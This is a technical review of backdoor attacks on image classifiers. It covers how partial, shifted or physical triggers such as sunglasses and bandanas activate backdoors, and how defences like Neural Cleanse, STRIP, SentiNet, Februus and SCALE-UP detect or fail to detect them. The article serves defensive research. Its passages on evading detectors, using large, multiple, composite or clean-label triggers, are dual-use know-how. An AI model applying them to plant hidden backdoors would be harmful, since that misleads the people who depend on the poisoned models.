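When the trigger moves, the number of visible pixels also doesn't predict whether the backdoor activates. Shifting a 3×3 patch by two or three pixels cut its success rate from 100% to below 50%, even though all nine pixels remained visible and unchanged. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021), a shorter version of their 2020 paper, used a black and grey patch in the corner of CIFAR-10 images and two convolutional networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34.

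Something other than the sliding filters must make the network sensitive to position. One candidate is the border of zeros that networks usually add around the image before applying the filters, since a filter can learn to detect a trigger near the corner together with those zeros. Another is the way networks reduce the resolution of their internal maps. They typically keep one value from each small block, and a shifted trigger falls across those blocks differently.

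Results from the face recogniser give some support to the idea about blocks. When Pasquini and Böhme moved the trigger, the success rate peaked at multiples of eight pixels. They suspected JPEG compression, which processes images in 8×8 blocks, but skipping compression after adding the trigger changed the success rate by less than two percentage points at every shift. A network that halves its resolution three times also produces a grid of eight pixels, which may be the better explanation.

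Li and colleagues also kept the trigger in place and changed its grey pixels, which originally had a value of 128. Darkening them sharply reduced the success rate, but brightening them made little difference, so an exact match evidently wasn't necessary. Darker grey is closer to the black pixels beside it, so darkening reduces the pattern's contrast, while brightening increases it. The face recogniser showed the same asymmetry, with a stronger trigger working better than the original.

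This sensitivity to position helps defenders, who can move a trigger without knowing what it looks like. Li and colleagues flipped each test image left to right, which cut the success rate of the corner patch from 100% to about 1% on both networks. Flipping did nothing against another attack whose trigger was symmetrical.

Their shrink-and-pad defence, which put the shrunken image at a random position, also worked. Shrinking by two pixels reduced the patch's success rate to 22.7% on VGG-19 and 14.9% on ResNet-34. Shrinking by four pixels reduced both to below 2%, but also lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.9% to 87.6% on VGG-19 and from 94.1% to 91.4% on ResNet-34.

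However, this weakness came from the training images. When Li and colleagues randomly flipped and shrank the poisoned images during training, the same patch still had a 100% success rate against both defences. In the chest X-ray experiments of Nwadike and colleagues, a network trained with its trigger at random locations also learned to respond to the trigger at random locations. How far a trigger can move and still work depends largely on whether its position varied during training.

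### Sunglasses, bandanas and other real triggers

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) tested real objects as triggers in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and earrings. They trained a separate set of face recognisers for each object.

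When a quarter of the training images were poisoned, six of the objects had success rates between 98% and 100% on VGG16, one of three networks tested. Earrings reached only 69%. Without a trigger, the rate was 10%, which is what a perfectly accurate classifier of ten people scores when the count includes the target person's own photographs.

The earrings' poor performance is not clear evidence that a trigger fails when it is too small or partly out of view. Wenger and colleagues rule out size, because the tattoos were about as small and worked well. Moving the earrings digitally to the middle of the face raised their success rate to 99%, and moving sunglasses from the face to the neck lowered theirs from 99% to 81%. But the team trained new models for each position, so these results show where a network learns a trigger easily, not what happens when a learned trigger moves.

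In other tests, which left the trained models unchanged, Wenger and colleagues blurred the test photographs, compressed them or added random noise. The attack's success rate stayed high for the two largest trigger objects, the bandana and sunglasses, even when the damage noticeably reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary photographs. For some of the smaller objects, success and accuracy fell together. Because the damage affects the face as well as the trigger, the success rate may stay high partly because the face has become harder to recognise.

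These backdoors were much more tolerant than the one in the CIFAR-10 experiments, probably because they were trained differently. Wenger and colleagues flipped their training photographs, including the poisoned ones, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 10% of their width or height. The objects also appeared in many settings. Li and colleagues printed some CIFAR-10 images with the trigger on them and photographed the prints from near and far. The ordinary backdoor failed on these photographs, while the version trained with random changes succeeded on all of them.

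A backdoor trained with a digital trigger can also be activated by a physical one. Wenger and colleagues pasted pictures of sunglasses and bandanas onto training photographs, and people wearing the real items then activated the backdoor about as often as the pasted versions did. Pasquini and Böhme had eight volunteers hold printed copies of their square up to a webcam. The printed and digital squares had similar success rates across changes in size, angle and position, although the network's confidence was generally lower for the printed ones.

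A tolerant backdoor also responds to objects other than the trigger. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers with 26 other accessories, such as hats, headbands, scarves and masks. More than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. The accessories activated it 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses activated it.

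The reason was that three of the ten volunteers wore ordinary glasses in the clean training photographs. When Wenger and colleagues removed those three people and retrained the network, all 15 pairs of sunglasses activated the backdoor every time, and the average activation rate for the other accessories rose above 50%. The network had apparently learned from the correctly labelled photographs of people in glasses not to treat glasses alone as the trigger. Adding correctly labelled photographs of five other bandanas similarly reduced false activations of the bandana backdoor but didn't eliminate them.

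This is probably the best available clue to how much of a trigger is needed to activate a backdoor. If the training data has no correctly labelled images that partly resemble the trigger, a network can learn to respond to anything similar to it. Clean images that share some of the trigger's features make the network rely on the rest. Correctly labelled images containing half of a patch should likewise make that half less effective, but these experiments didn't test this.

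Newer tests that hide a trigger piece by piece on an image classifier are hard to find. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) cites 2023 work in remarking that partial triggers have been "quite effective" on convolutional image networks, but it gives no success rates or rates for images without a trigger. *BEAT* (2025) reports that a partly hidden vase activated a backdoor, but in an agent that acts on images and text rather than in a classifier. It gives individual examples of this, not a success rate for partly hidden vases.

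## How does trigger inversion work, and why does it return a smaller pattern?

Researchers can cover part of a trigger only if they know what the trigger is. A defender who downloads a trained model usually has only the model and some correctly labelled images, so they have to search for a pattern that makes the model assign most images to one class. This search, called trigger inversion, looks for the smallest pattern that works. That pattern is often much smaller than the one the attacker planted, which makes it relevant to how much of a trigger is needed.

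### Neural Cleanse, step by step

Most later methods build on the one that Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced in *Neural Cleanse* (2019). It starts from a simple inequality. If a planted trigger sends images of every class to the target class, then the smallest pattern that does this can't be larger than the trigger. Sending all images to an ordinary class should take a much larger pattern, because it has to overcome the real differences between classes. Write |T| for the mask sum of the planted trigger, and δ for the smallest mask sum that sends nearly all images to a given class:

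δ(target class) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(any other class)

The first part holds for any trigger that works on all images, but the second is an assumption about attackers and networks that sometimes fails.

The search itself uses the stamping formula. For each class c, an optimiser looks for the mask m and pattern p that minimise

loss( f((1 − m) · x + m · p), c ) + λ‖m‖₁

over a set of clean images x. The first term is small when the network assigns the stamped images to class c. In the second term, ‖m‖₁ is the mask sum and λ sets how heavily it counts. Without this penalty, the search could simply paint a picture of class c over the whole image.

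The planted triggers used only mask values of 0 and 1, but the optimiser needs values it can change gradually. It calculates how a slight change in each mask value and colour would affect the total, adjusts them all a little in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats. As it runs, the method also adjusts λ so that more than 99% of the clean images end up in class c.

After running the search for every class, the defender has one mask sum per class and checks whether any is unusually small. Suppose a ten-class model gives mask sums of 20, 90, 93, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 107 and 110. The median is 99. The distances from the median are 79, 9, 6, 4, 1, 1, 3, 6, 8 and 11, and the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 6. Multiplying it by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data, gives 8.9.

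The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median divided by this scaled deviation. For the class with a mask sum of 20, the index is 79 / 8.9, which is also about 8.9. Neural Cleanse flags a class when its index is above 2 and its mask sum is below the median.

Medians are useful here because a single extreme value barely moves them. The same ten numbers have a mean of 92 and a standard deviation of about 25, so the suspicious class would be only 2.9 standard deviations from the mean. The threshold of 2 is fairly lenient, though. In this example, Neural Cleanse would flag any class with a mask sum below about 81, only 18% below the median.

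### Recovered and planted patterns compared

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. They poisoned four with a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two were face recognisers from another research group, which had designed triggers that covered 7% of the image and excited chosen neurons. One of these two has a square trigger and seems to be the one Pasquini and Böhme later used for their covering tests.

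All six backdoored networks had an anomaly index above 3, and the clean versions all stayed below 2. The recovered patterns also worked at least as well as the planted ones, with success rates above 97.5%. Most were considerably smaller:

| Network | Planted mask sum | Recovered mask sum | Recovered / planted | Share of activation increase kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 16 | 12.0 | 75% | 85% |
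| Traffic signs, 43 classes | 16 | 14.7 | 92% | 87% |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 | 91% | 84% |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 | 30% | 68% |
| Faces, 2,622 people, square | 3,481 | 311.2 | 9% | 40% |
| Faces, 2,622 people, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | 16% | 45% |

On the first four networks, the recovered pattern appeared in the same place as the planted square and looked roughly like it. On the last two, it appeared somewhere else and looked different.

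### Why the recovered pattern is smaller

Wang, Yao and colleagues give two reasons. The penalty removes pixels that the backdoor doesn't need, and the network may never have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour, so a slightly different pattern can work better than the original.

The invented nine-pixel trigger from the discussion of average curves shows how the penalty works. Each pixel added 2 to the target class's score, and the most resistant image switched when the trigger added more than 14. Eight pixels add 16, which is enough to switch every image, so the search can drop the ninth and reduce the mask sum. In the version where one pixel added 10 and the others 1 each, the strong pixel and five weak ones add 15, so the search can drop the other three.

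A smaller mask sum can mean fewer pixels or more transparent ones. The mask sum of 171 recovered from the 65-person network could come from 171 solid pixels or from all 576 at an opacity of 0.3. The search can also choose new colours. The planted squares were white, but the patterns recovered from networks that take colour images contained many pixels of other colours.

A recovered pattern that is 30% of the planted trigger's size doesn't show that 30% of the planted trigger is enough. Researchers would have to test that by stamping only the matching part of the original trigger, in its original colours, and measuring the success rate. Even if that part worked, it would be the best part an optimiser could find, and a branch covering some of a sticker is unlikely to leave exactly that part visible. A pattern recovered in a different place is an alternative trigger rather than part of the planted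 one.

### Do both patterns excite the same neurons?

Wang, Yao and colleagues also compared the two patterns inside the network. They ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how differently each responded to clean and triggered images. The backdoor still worked when they set all but the top 1% of these neurons to zero.

They then averaged the activations of those top neurons over 1,000 images. On the traffic-sign network, the average was 43 for clean images, 270 for images with the recovered pattern and 304 for images with the planted one. The last column of the table gives the recovered pattern's increase over clean images as a share of the planted pattern's increase. For this network, the share is (270 − 43) / (304 − 43), or 87%.

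On the two networks from the other group, the recovered patterns kept less than half the increase but still sent nearly all images to the target class. The planted triggers apparently activate these neurons more than necessary, which would help explain why a backdoor can still work after some damage to its trigger.

A pruning experiment suggests that the recovered pattern and the planted trigger don't rely on exactly the same neurons in the square-trigger face recogniser, a difference the averages can't show. Wang, Yao and colleagues switched off 30% of the layer's neurons, starting with those that the recovered pattern affected most. The recovered pattern's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the planted trigger's was still 87.3%. On the traffic-sign network, the two rates fell together to nearly zero.

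Retraining gave better results. The researchers stamped the recovered pattern on a fifth of a set of training images, kept the correct labels, and trained each network for one more epoch. The planted trigger's success rate fell to 6.7% or less on all six networks. The recovered pattern helped on the four networks with white-square triggers, since retraining them on clean images alone left success rates above 93%. The evidence that it helped is much weaker for the other two, where clean images alone reduced the rates to 10.9% and 0%.

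### When the trigger is large, or there are many of them

The assumption that the target class has an unusually small mask fails if the attacker uses a large enough trigger. Wang, Yao and colleagues enlarged the white square on 32×32 traffic-sign images from 4×4 to 16×16 pixels, and the recovered masks grew too. Once the square was larger than 14×14, or 19% of the image, the target class's mask was about as large as those of ordinary classes and its anomaly index fell below 2.

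The largest trigger that Neural Cleanse can detect depends on how large the ordinary masks are. It detected triggers covering up to 39% of the image on the 1,283-person network, but only up to 18% on MNIST. Wang, Yao and colleagues explain that with more classes, sending all images to an ordinary class takes a larger pattern, so a large trigger still stands out.

The growth of the recovered masks also suggests that a small part of a large trigger may not be enough to activate the backdoor. If a small corner of a 14×14 square had been enough, the search could have returned that corner, and the recovered mask would have stayed small. Either small pieces weren't enough, or the search missed pieces that were. The first is plausible because traffic signs contain plenty of white, and a network that responded to every small white area would misclassify clean training images.

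Planting several backdoors with different target classes also makes detection harder, because small masks no longer stand out. If five of the ten classes in the earlier example had mask sums of 20, 22, 24, 26 and 28, and the others 100, 102, 105, 107 and 110, the median would be 64 and the scaled deviation about 60. The smallest mask would score only 0.7. On the traffic-sign network, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 classes had a backdoor. The search still recovered a correct, small pattern for each of these classes, so a person looking through the patterns could have noticed them.

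### A better search finds smaller patterns

The size of a recovered pattern also depends on how good the search is. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), Tao, Shen and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse often gets stuck on patterns much larger than the smallest possible, and they traced this to the multiplication of mask and pattern. Where the mask value is near 0, changing the pattern's colour has almost no effect on the image, so the optimiser gets little information about which colour would be better. Where the colour is wrong, raising the mask value doesn't help.

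The penalty doesn't favour a few strong pixels over many faint ones with the same mask sum, so Neural Cleanse tends to return faint changes to many pixels.

Tao and colleagues used Neural Cleanse on an ImageNet model with no planted backdoor to search for a pattern that would make the model classify loggerhead turtles as kangaroos. The pattern it found changed about 27,000 pixels, more than half of the image, and worked on 28% of new turtle images. When the researchers removed the faintest changes until 822 pixels remained, the pattern still worked on 22%.

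ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference between 28% and 22% is three turtle images, which is too few to conclude that 97% of the pattern was useless. The search was also set to reach 90% success on the 50 training images it used, so much of the pattern was probably fitted to those images and didn't work on others. Because nobody had planted a trigger in this model, the result can't show how much of a planted trigger is needed.

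The faint pixels mattered on CIFAR-10. When Tao and colleagues reduced the Neural Cleanse patterns for every pair of classes to the size of the patterns their own method found, the average success rate fell from 65.5% to 39.8%. Their own patterns averaged 78.2%.

Their method has no mask. Each pixel has two variables, b₊ for making it brighter and b₋ for making it darker, and the change to the pixel is

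½(tanh(b₊) + 1) · 255 − ½(tanh(b₋) + 1) · 255

Each half of this expression runs from 0 to 255 and is almost flat at both ends, so pixels tend to settle at either no change or the maximum change. The penalty sums similar curves over all pixels, so it approximates a count of changed pixels. On eight pairs of ImageNet classes, the resulting patterns averaged about 580 pixels and 62% success, compared with about 26,500 pixels and 42% for Neural Cleanse.

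The method also found smaller patterns in two networks that did have planted triggers, both from TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection. The recovered pattern shrank from 381 pixels to 86 in one network and from 616 to 351 in the other. A better search may therefore find a smaller pattern, so the size of a recovered pattern is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest one that works.

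A better search can even detect a backdoor that has no patch. On four networks backdoored with the warping attack WaNet, Neural Cleanse gave anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74 and detected none of them. The new method gave indices between 2.25 and 3.15. According to Tao and colleagues, these networks had learned low-level features such as curly lines, which a small pattern can imitate. What a network learns from a trigger can therefore be much smaller than the trigger.

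### Fixing the size and measuring success

Neural Cleanse fixes the success rate and looks for the smallest mask that reaches it. *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and colleagues, 2020) instead fixes a small square and measures how many images the best pattern inside it can send to another class.

Their method targets visible objects that look natural in a scene, such as a tennis ball next to a chihuahua. An attacker might use such an object on only one class of images, and Neural Cleanse isn't designed for that, since it looks for a single pattern that works on all classes. Xiang and colleagues therefore test every ordered pair of classes separately:

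1. Choose a true class and a possible target class.
2. Place a square at the same arbitrary position on all clean images of the true class.
3. Optimise only the colours inside the square, so that as many of these images as possible move to the target class, and record the share that do.
4. Repeat for several square widths, from 8% to 22% of the image width, and average the shares.
5. Report a backdoor if the highest average for any pair is above a threshold.

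Each search is easier than in Neural Cleanse because the mask is fixed, but there are many more searches. Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs, so trying five widths for each pair takes 450 searches. A hundred classes would take 49,500.

Xiang and colleagues tested nine backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. Any threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 separated the two groups perfectly, and the highest-scoring pair was always the one the attacker had used. Neural Cleanse detected two of the nine, even though the researchers had tuned its λ for each attack. In those two cases, the trigger also affected images from classes the attacker hadn't poisoned.

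The method depends on part of a trigger being enough, because the square may be too small for the whole object. Xiang and colleagues tested this directly by cropping the planted objects around their centres. The percentages in the headings presumably refer to area:

| Trigger object | True class → target class | Whole object | Cropped to 64% | Cropped to 36% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | Cat → dog | 99.3% | 84.6% | 73.2% |
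| Butterfly | Deer → horse | 98.0% | 67.8% | 26.3% |
| Rainbow | Airplane → bird | 96.4% | 96.0% | 29.1% |
| Bug and butterfly | Frog → bird | 98.0% | 81.7% | 60.2% |
| Gas tank | Truck → automobile | 97.9% | 91.4% | 46.0% |
| Marmot | Road → bed | 92.0% | 86.0% | 69.0% |
| Tennis ball | Chihuahua → Abyssinian cat | 84.0% | 78.0% | 62.0% |
| Bullet holes | Digit 3 → digit 8 | 91.4% | 41.7% | 20.7% |
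| Sunglasses | One person → another | 93.3% | 40.0% | 26.7% |

This experiment is better evidence about partial triggers than any recovered pattern, because it uses the planted objects themselves. The average success rate fell from 94% with the whole trigger to 74% with 64% of it and 46% with 36% of it. Xiang and colleagues describe the success rate as still high for most of the attacks, which is fair with 64% of the trigger, but with 36% only four of the nine backdoors worked on more than half of the images. They also don't report how often images without the trigger were classified as the target class, and that rate could be substantial for similar classes such as cats and dogs.

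The detection method also relies on the objects appearing in different positions in the training images. When Xiang and colleagues instead trained a network with the butterfly always in the bottom left corner, the butterfly worked as a trigger on 99.7% of images when placed there, 47.8% when moved up by one row of pixels, and 14.4% when moved right by one column. At random positions it worked on only 4.1%. A search in the top left corner would probably miss a backdoor like this.

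### Small patterns without a backdoor

A small pattern can also make a clean network misclassify images as a particular class. Tao and colleagues found a 39-pixel pattern that made a clean CIFAR-10 network classify 83% of planes as dogs. If one person in a set of face photographs always wears the same unusual glasses, the glasses can act as a trigger even though nobody planted one. Researchers call these natural backdoors. An attacker could exploit them, but they are false alarms for a defender checking whether someone tampered with the model.

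Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 23 classes on the backdoored 1,283-person network. If mask sums were normally distributed, about 29 ordinary classes would fall below the threshold by chance. But the network's clean version had no flagged classes, so chance probably doesn't explain all the false alarms. Poisoning may also have made some classes other than the target easier to reach.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, describes natural triggers as a substantial source of false alarms. It also describes a remedy, Ex-Ray, which checks whether a recovered pattern does more than imitate the ordinary difference between two classes.

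Suppose a search finds a pattern that makes a classifier label deer as horses. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest set of neurons in one layer for which swapping activations between deer and horse images also swaps the predictions. It then does the same for deer images with and without the pattern. If the two sets of neurons overlap substantially, the pattern probably just adds horse features, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Reese and colleagues report that this improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and that of another scanner by 17–41%.

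False alarms are also more likely when the defender has few clean images, because a small pattern that works on five images is easier to find than one that works on 200. In one test by Xiang and colleagues, their method needed more than ten images per class to clearly separate the clean network from the backdoored one.

### How inversion does in recent evaluations

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew larger. The main alternative, searching a network's weights for statistical anomalies, is much faster but became less effective on large models.

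Competition results may be better than an ordinary defender could get, because the teams had many example networks labelled clean or backdoored. One method, TopoTrigger, recovers several varied patterns, favours those made of few separate pieces, and passes their features to a second network that classifies the model as clean or backdoored. Its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of example networks.

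Trigger inversion has also become faster. Neural Cleanse needed about 5.2 hours to search all 1,283 classes of the face recogniser, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that stopped early and continued only with the most promising classes and a random sample. K-Arm, another method from the programme, reduced scanning time by 62–99% compared with two earlier methods by switching between classes according to how small each pattern is and how quickly it is shrinking. The rate of shrinkage matters because the real target class can start with a large pattern. In one TrojAI model, its pattern stayed larger than those of many other classes until the fifth round of optimisation.

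Independent tests are less encouraging. In *The Last Line of Defense* (2025), Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. They found that over 73% of the defences had been evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used the full 1,000-class ImageNet. They also ran Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors, Unicorn and BAN, on ten poisoned models.

The detectors found backdoors planted with BadNets and with AdvDoor, which uses a computed pattern that fools a network on many images. They missed successful backdoors planted with Narcissus, which alters only training images from the target class and keeps their correct labels. Detection was slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other architectures. With only ten models, one more detection changes the rate by ten percentage points, so the experiment is better evidence that Narcissus can evade these detectors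 than it is of their general success rate.

Inversion also has trouble with newer kinds of models. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) tested defences on adapted versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Neural Cleanse took six hours and Tao and colleagues' method took eight, and both performed worse than the paper's own inversion method. But that method needs many images. Its recovered triggers worked 5–10% less well with 500 images than with the recommended 1,000, and 50–60% less well with 100.

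The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) concludes that Neural Cleanse and its extensions worked well at first on single triggers but struggle significantly with composite ones, such as a hat and a bow tie that activate the backdoor only when both are present. More generally, backdoors that respond to a narrower range of patterns are harder to invert, and the trigger's opacity during training also affects how well inversion works.

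## Can a trigger be detected in a single input image?

A defender can inspect each image before trusting its prediction, instead of searching the model. This suits models already in use, including those behind web services that return only an answer. These detectors alter the image and check whether the prediction changes as it would for an image without a trigger.

Many of these alterations also weaken the trigger. A partial trigger might be just strong enough to activate the backdoor in the original image but not in the altered copies, and so escape detection. The main experiments below all used complete triggers, so any conclusions about partial triggers are inferences.

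### Overlaying clean images

If a trigger works on any image, it should still work when another picture is blended over it. An ordinary handwritten 8 becomes ambiguous when blended with a 5. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, turned this difference into a detector. STRIP blends the incoming image with N different clean images and runs the model on each blend. If the model gives class i a probability of yᵢ, the entropy of that output is

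H = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and 3.32 when ten classes share it equally. STRIP averages the entropy over the N blends and flags the image if the average is below a threshold. To set the threshold, the defender measures the entropy of clean images, fits a normal distribution to the results, and picks the value that only 1% of clean images should fall below.

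Suppose a three-class model produces four kinds of output. The table shows how many of ten overlays give each kind for three invented images:

| Class probabilities | Entropy | Full trigger | Half the trigger covered | Clean image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.16 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.57 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.50 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
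| **Average entropy** | | **0.16** | **0.70** | **1.07** |

The clean image's average is (3 × 0.57 + 3 × 1.00 + 4 × 1.50) / 10 = 1.07. With a threshold of 0.5, STRIP flags the full trigger but misses the half-covered one, which dominates only six of the ten overlays. The half-covered trigger may still work on the original image, where no second picture weakens it.

Gao and colleagues describe their score as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula measures how uncertain the model's prediction is for each blend. If a model assigned ten blends to ten different classes with high confidence, the average entropy would be close to zero and STRIP would flag the image. The method therefore depends on blends of clean images being ambiguous. These blends were much less ambiguous on MNIST, where clean images had an average entropy of about 0.2, than on CIFAR-10, where it was about 1.

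This may be why MNIST gave the worst result. Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images, with 100 overlays per image, and set the threshold to flag 1% of clean images. STRIP missed 1.85% of digits with a nine-pixel square, which covered 1.15% of the image. It missed none with a heart pattern as large as the digit image, and none in the tests on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs.

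Missing a partial trigger is harmless if the trigger is too weak to change the model's prediction. On a shallow CIFAR-10 network, STRIP missed 0.6% of triggered images at the same setting, but the model no longer assigned most of those images to the target class. A partial trigger is dangerous when it changes the prediction on the original image but is too weak to do so on the blends.

### Copying part of the image into others

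Another approach is to cut a suspicious region out of the image, paste it into clean images and check whether the classifier gives them the original image's label. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) finds the region with Grad-CAM, which shows which parts of an image influenced a prediction. Grad-CAM takes the maps of local features from a late layer of the network, weights each map by how strongly it raises the predicted class's score, and adds them up to make a heat map.

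SentiNet keeps the parts of the heat map above 15% of its maximum. It also makes versions that leave out areas supporting other likely classes, because those areas probably contain the real object. It then computes two numbers for each region:

1. The number of clean test images that take the suspicious image's label when SentiNet pastes the region into them.
2. The model's average confidence when SentiNet pastes noise of the same shape instead.

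SentiNet also measures the model's confidence when noise replaces the suspected region, because a large region can change predictions simply by hiding the object underneath. A small trigger should change many labels, while noise in its place should leave the model confident. SentiNet fits a boundary to the results for clean images and flags inputs whose results fall far enough beyond it.

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on a face recogniser with a square trigger. This was apparently the 2,622-person network from the inversion tests, whose square covered 7% of the image. The trigger worked on 368 of 400 images, and SentiNet detected 365 of those. SentiNet did worse on a BadNets sign detector with a yellow flower as its trigger, detecting 114 of 134 successful attacks and wrongly flagging 19 of 145 clean signs. Chou and colleagues attribute this to a coarser heat map, which probably included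 irrelevant parts of the sign.

SentiNet's first number is effectively the attack success rate of the copied region. If a partial trigger works on 40% of images, pasting it into 100 clean images will change only about 40 labels. That might not be enough to flag the suspicious image, even if the trigger worked on it.

The region can also miss part of the trigger. Chou and colleagues note that removing areas associated with other classes could leave only a piece of an attacker's patch, though they think such a patch would be very hard to build. A backdoor that needs both a hat and a bow tie poses a similar problem, because copying only the hat would not activate it. In one test with two separate patches, SentiNet found both in 97.4% of images, but either patch alone could fool the model.

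In *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023), Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues copy central rectangles of 16 sizes, from 10% to 90% of the image's height, instead of using a heat map. They paste the suspicious image's centre into clean images and record how often those images take its label and how often they keep their own. They also paste the centres of clean images into the suspicious image and record how often it keeps its label and how often it takes the clean image's label. For a fifth measure, they add random noise to the suspicious image and record how often it keeps its label.

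Each measure gives 16 numbers, one for each rectangle size or noise level. Outlier detectors learn the usual values from only 30 clean images and combine their results into one score.

Fu and colleagues report their results as AUROC, the probability that a random triggered image gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. They ran STRIP on the same networks:

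| Dataset | Trigger | Fu and colleagues | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One pixel in the centre | 0.989 | 0.782 |
| MNIST | Two pixels, in the centre and the upper left | 0.965 | 0.959 |
| MNIST | Four pixels in the corners | 0.953 | 0.937 |
| Traffic signs | White square | 0.969 | 0.932 |
| CIFAR-10 | Warping of the whole image (WaNet) | 0.924 | 0.510 |
| Traffic signs | Warping of the whole image (WaNet) | 0.992 | 0.424 |

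Copying in both directions helps when the trigger is in the corner pixels. On a 28×28 digit, even the largest central rectangle leaves out a border about one pixel wide, so copying that rectangle into a clean image misses a trigger at the very corners. Pasting a clean centre into the triggered image leaves the corners intact, so the model should keep predicting the target class even though most of the original digit is gone.

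The AUROC for the two-pixel trigger doesn't show whether one pixel was enough to activate the backdoor or both were needed, because the outlier detectors can flag either pattern. If the middle pixel was enough, a central rectangle could activate the backdoor by copying that pixel without the other. But if the backdoor needed both, pasting even the smallest clean centre over the triggered image would remove the middle pixel and change the prediction, whereas such a small change would rarely affect an ordinary digit.

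### Removing the influential region

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) also uses Grad-CAM, but it removes the influential region instead of testing it. It covers the region with a plain box, uses a generative network to fill the gap with plausible image content, and then classifies the repaired image. It treats every image this way, so it doesn't compute a detection score. Its measure of success is how far the attack success rate falls.

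On CIFAR-10, an 8×8 flower covering 6.25% of the image had a success rate of 100% before the repair and 0.25% after it. The model classified 90.1% of the repaired images correctly, close to its 90.8% accuracy on untouched clean images. On 224×224 Belgian traffic signs, the success rate of a 32×32 sticker fell from 100% to 0.12%.

Unlike the copying methods, Februus can stop an attack without finding the whole trigger, as long as the part it leaves behind is too little to activate the backdoor. Removing any piece is enough when the backdoor requires every pixel of its trigger, but Februus has to remove nearly all of the trigger when a small fragment still works. Backdoors that still activate when their triggers are damaged should therefore be easier for STRIP to detect but harder for Februus to stop.

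Februus may have removed the triggers completely, so the low success rates after repair don't show that fragments of these triggers fail. We can't tell from the success rate alone how much of each trigger was left.

Partial triggers could also interfere with the first step. If half a trigger only just outweighs the evidence for the true class, the heat map may spread across both the trigger and the object. Februus could then remove part of the object, including some of the evidence against the target class, while leaving enough of the trigger to work. The defender can't simply remove more, because removal also damages clean images. Doan and colleagues chose the largest removal that lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

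Large triggers mostly reduce the model's accuracy on repaired images. When a Post-it note covered a quarter of a German traffic sign, the attack succeeded only 1.93% of the time after repair, but the model classified just 80.6% of the repaired signs correctly. Accuracy started to fall once the note covered more than 14% of the image.

### Multiplying the pixel values

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, start from the earlier finding that brightening a trigger doesn't stop it working. Since a defender doesn't know where the trigger is, SCALE-UP brightens the whole image. It multiplies every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by factors such as 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and caps the results at 1. Its score is the share of brightened copies that keep the original label:

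score = (number of factors n for which f(n · x) = f(x)) / (number of factors)

SCALE-UP scores an image by the fraction of five scaling factors at which it keeps its label, and flags images that score above a chosen threshold. For example, an image that keeps its label at four factors scores 0.8. SCALE-UP needs only predicted labels, whereas STRIP needs probabilities.

On CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP's AUROC was 0.971 for BadNets, 0.918 for WaNet and 0.945 for the faint perturbations of SSBA. STRIP scored 0.989, 0.475 and 0.498 on the same attacks. On TinyImageNet, SCALE-UP's AUROC stayed above 0.93 for patch triggers of several sizes.

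The SSBA result is puzzling if the method depends on the trigger surviving multiplication. Suppose a faint disturbance raises a pixel from 0.60 to 0.62. Multiplying by 3 and capping the results at 1 makes both values 1, so the disturbance disappears. It would remain or grow only in dark areas.

Guo and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation, but it covers only a simplified model as the number of poisoned images approaches the number of clean ones, far more than most attacks use. Alternatively, the network may default to the target class when it can't recognise an image, as the backdoored face recogniser did with small faces. Brightened copies of triggered images would then keep the target label even if the trigger were no longer visible, while brightened copies of other images would switch to it.

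Counting how many brightened clean images end up in the target class would test this idea. If the idea is right, SCALE-UP should detect partial triggers fairly well, because any image assigned to the target class would tend to stay there when brightened. For the same reason, SCALE-UP would also tend to flag ordinary images of the target class. Guo and colleagues found that clean images from some classes kept their labels more often than others, and they used 100 clean images per class to adjust for this.

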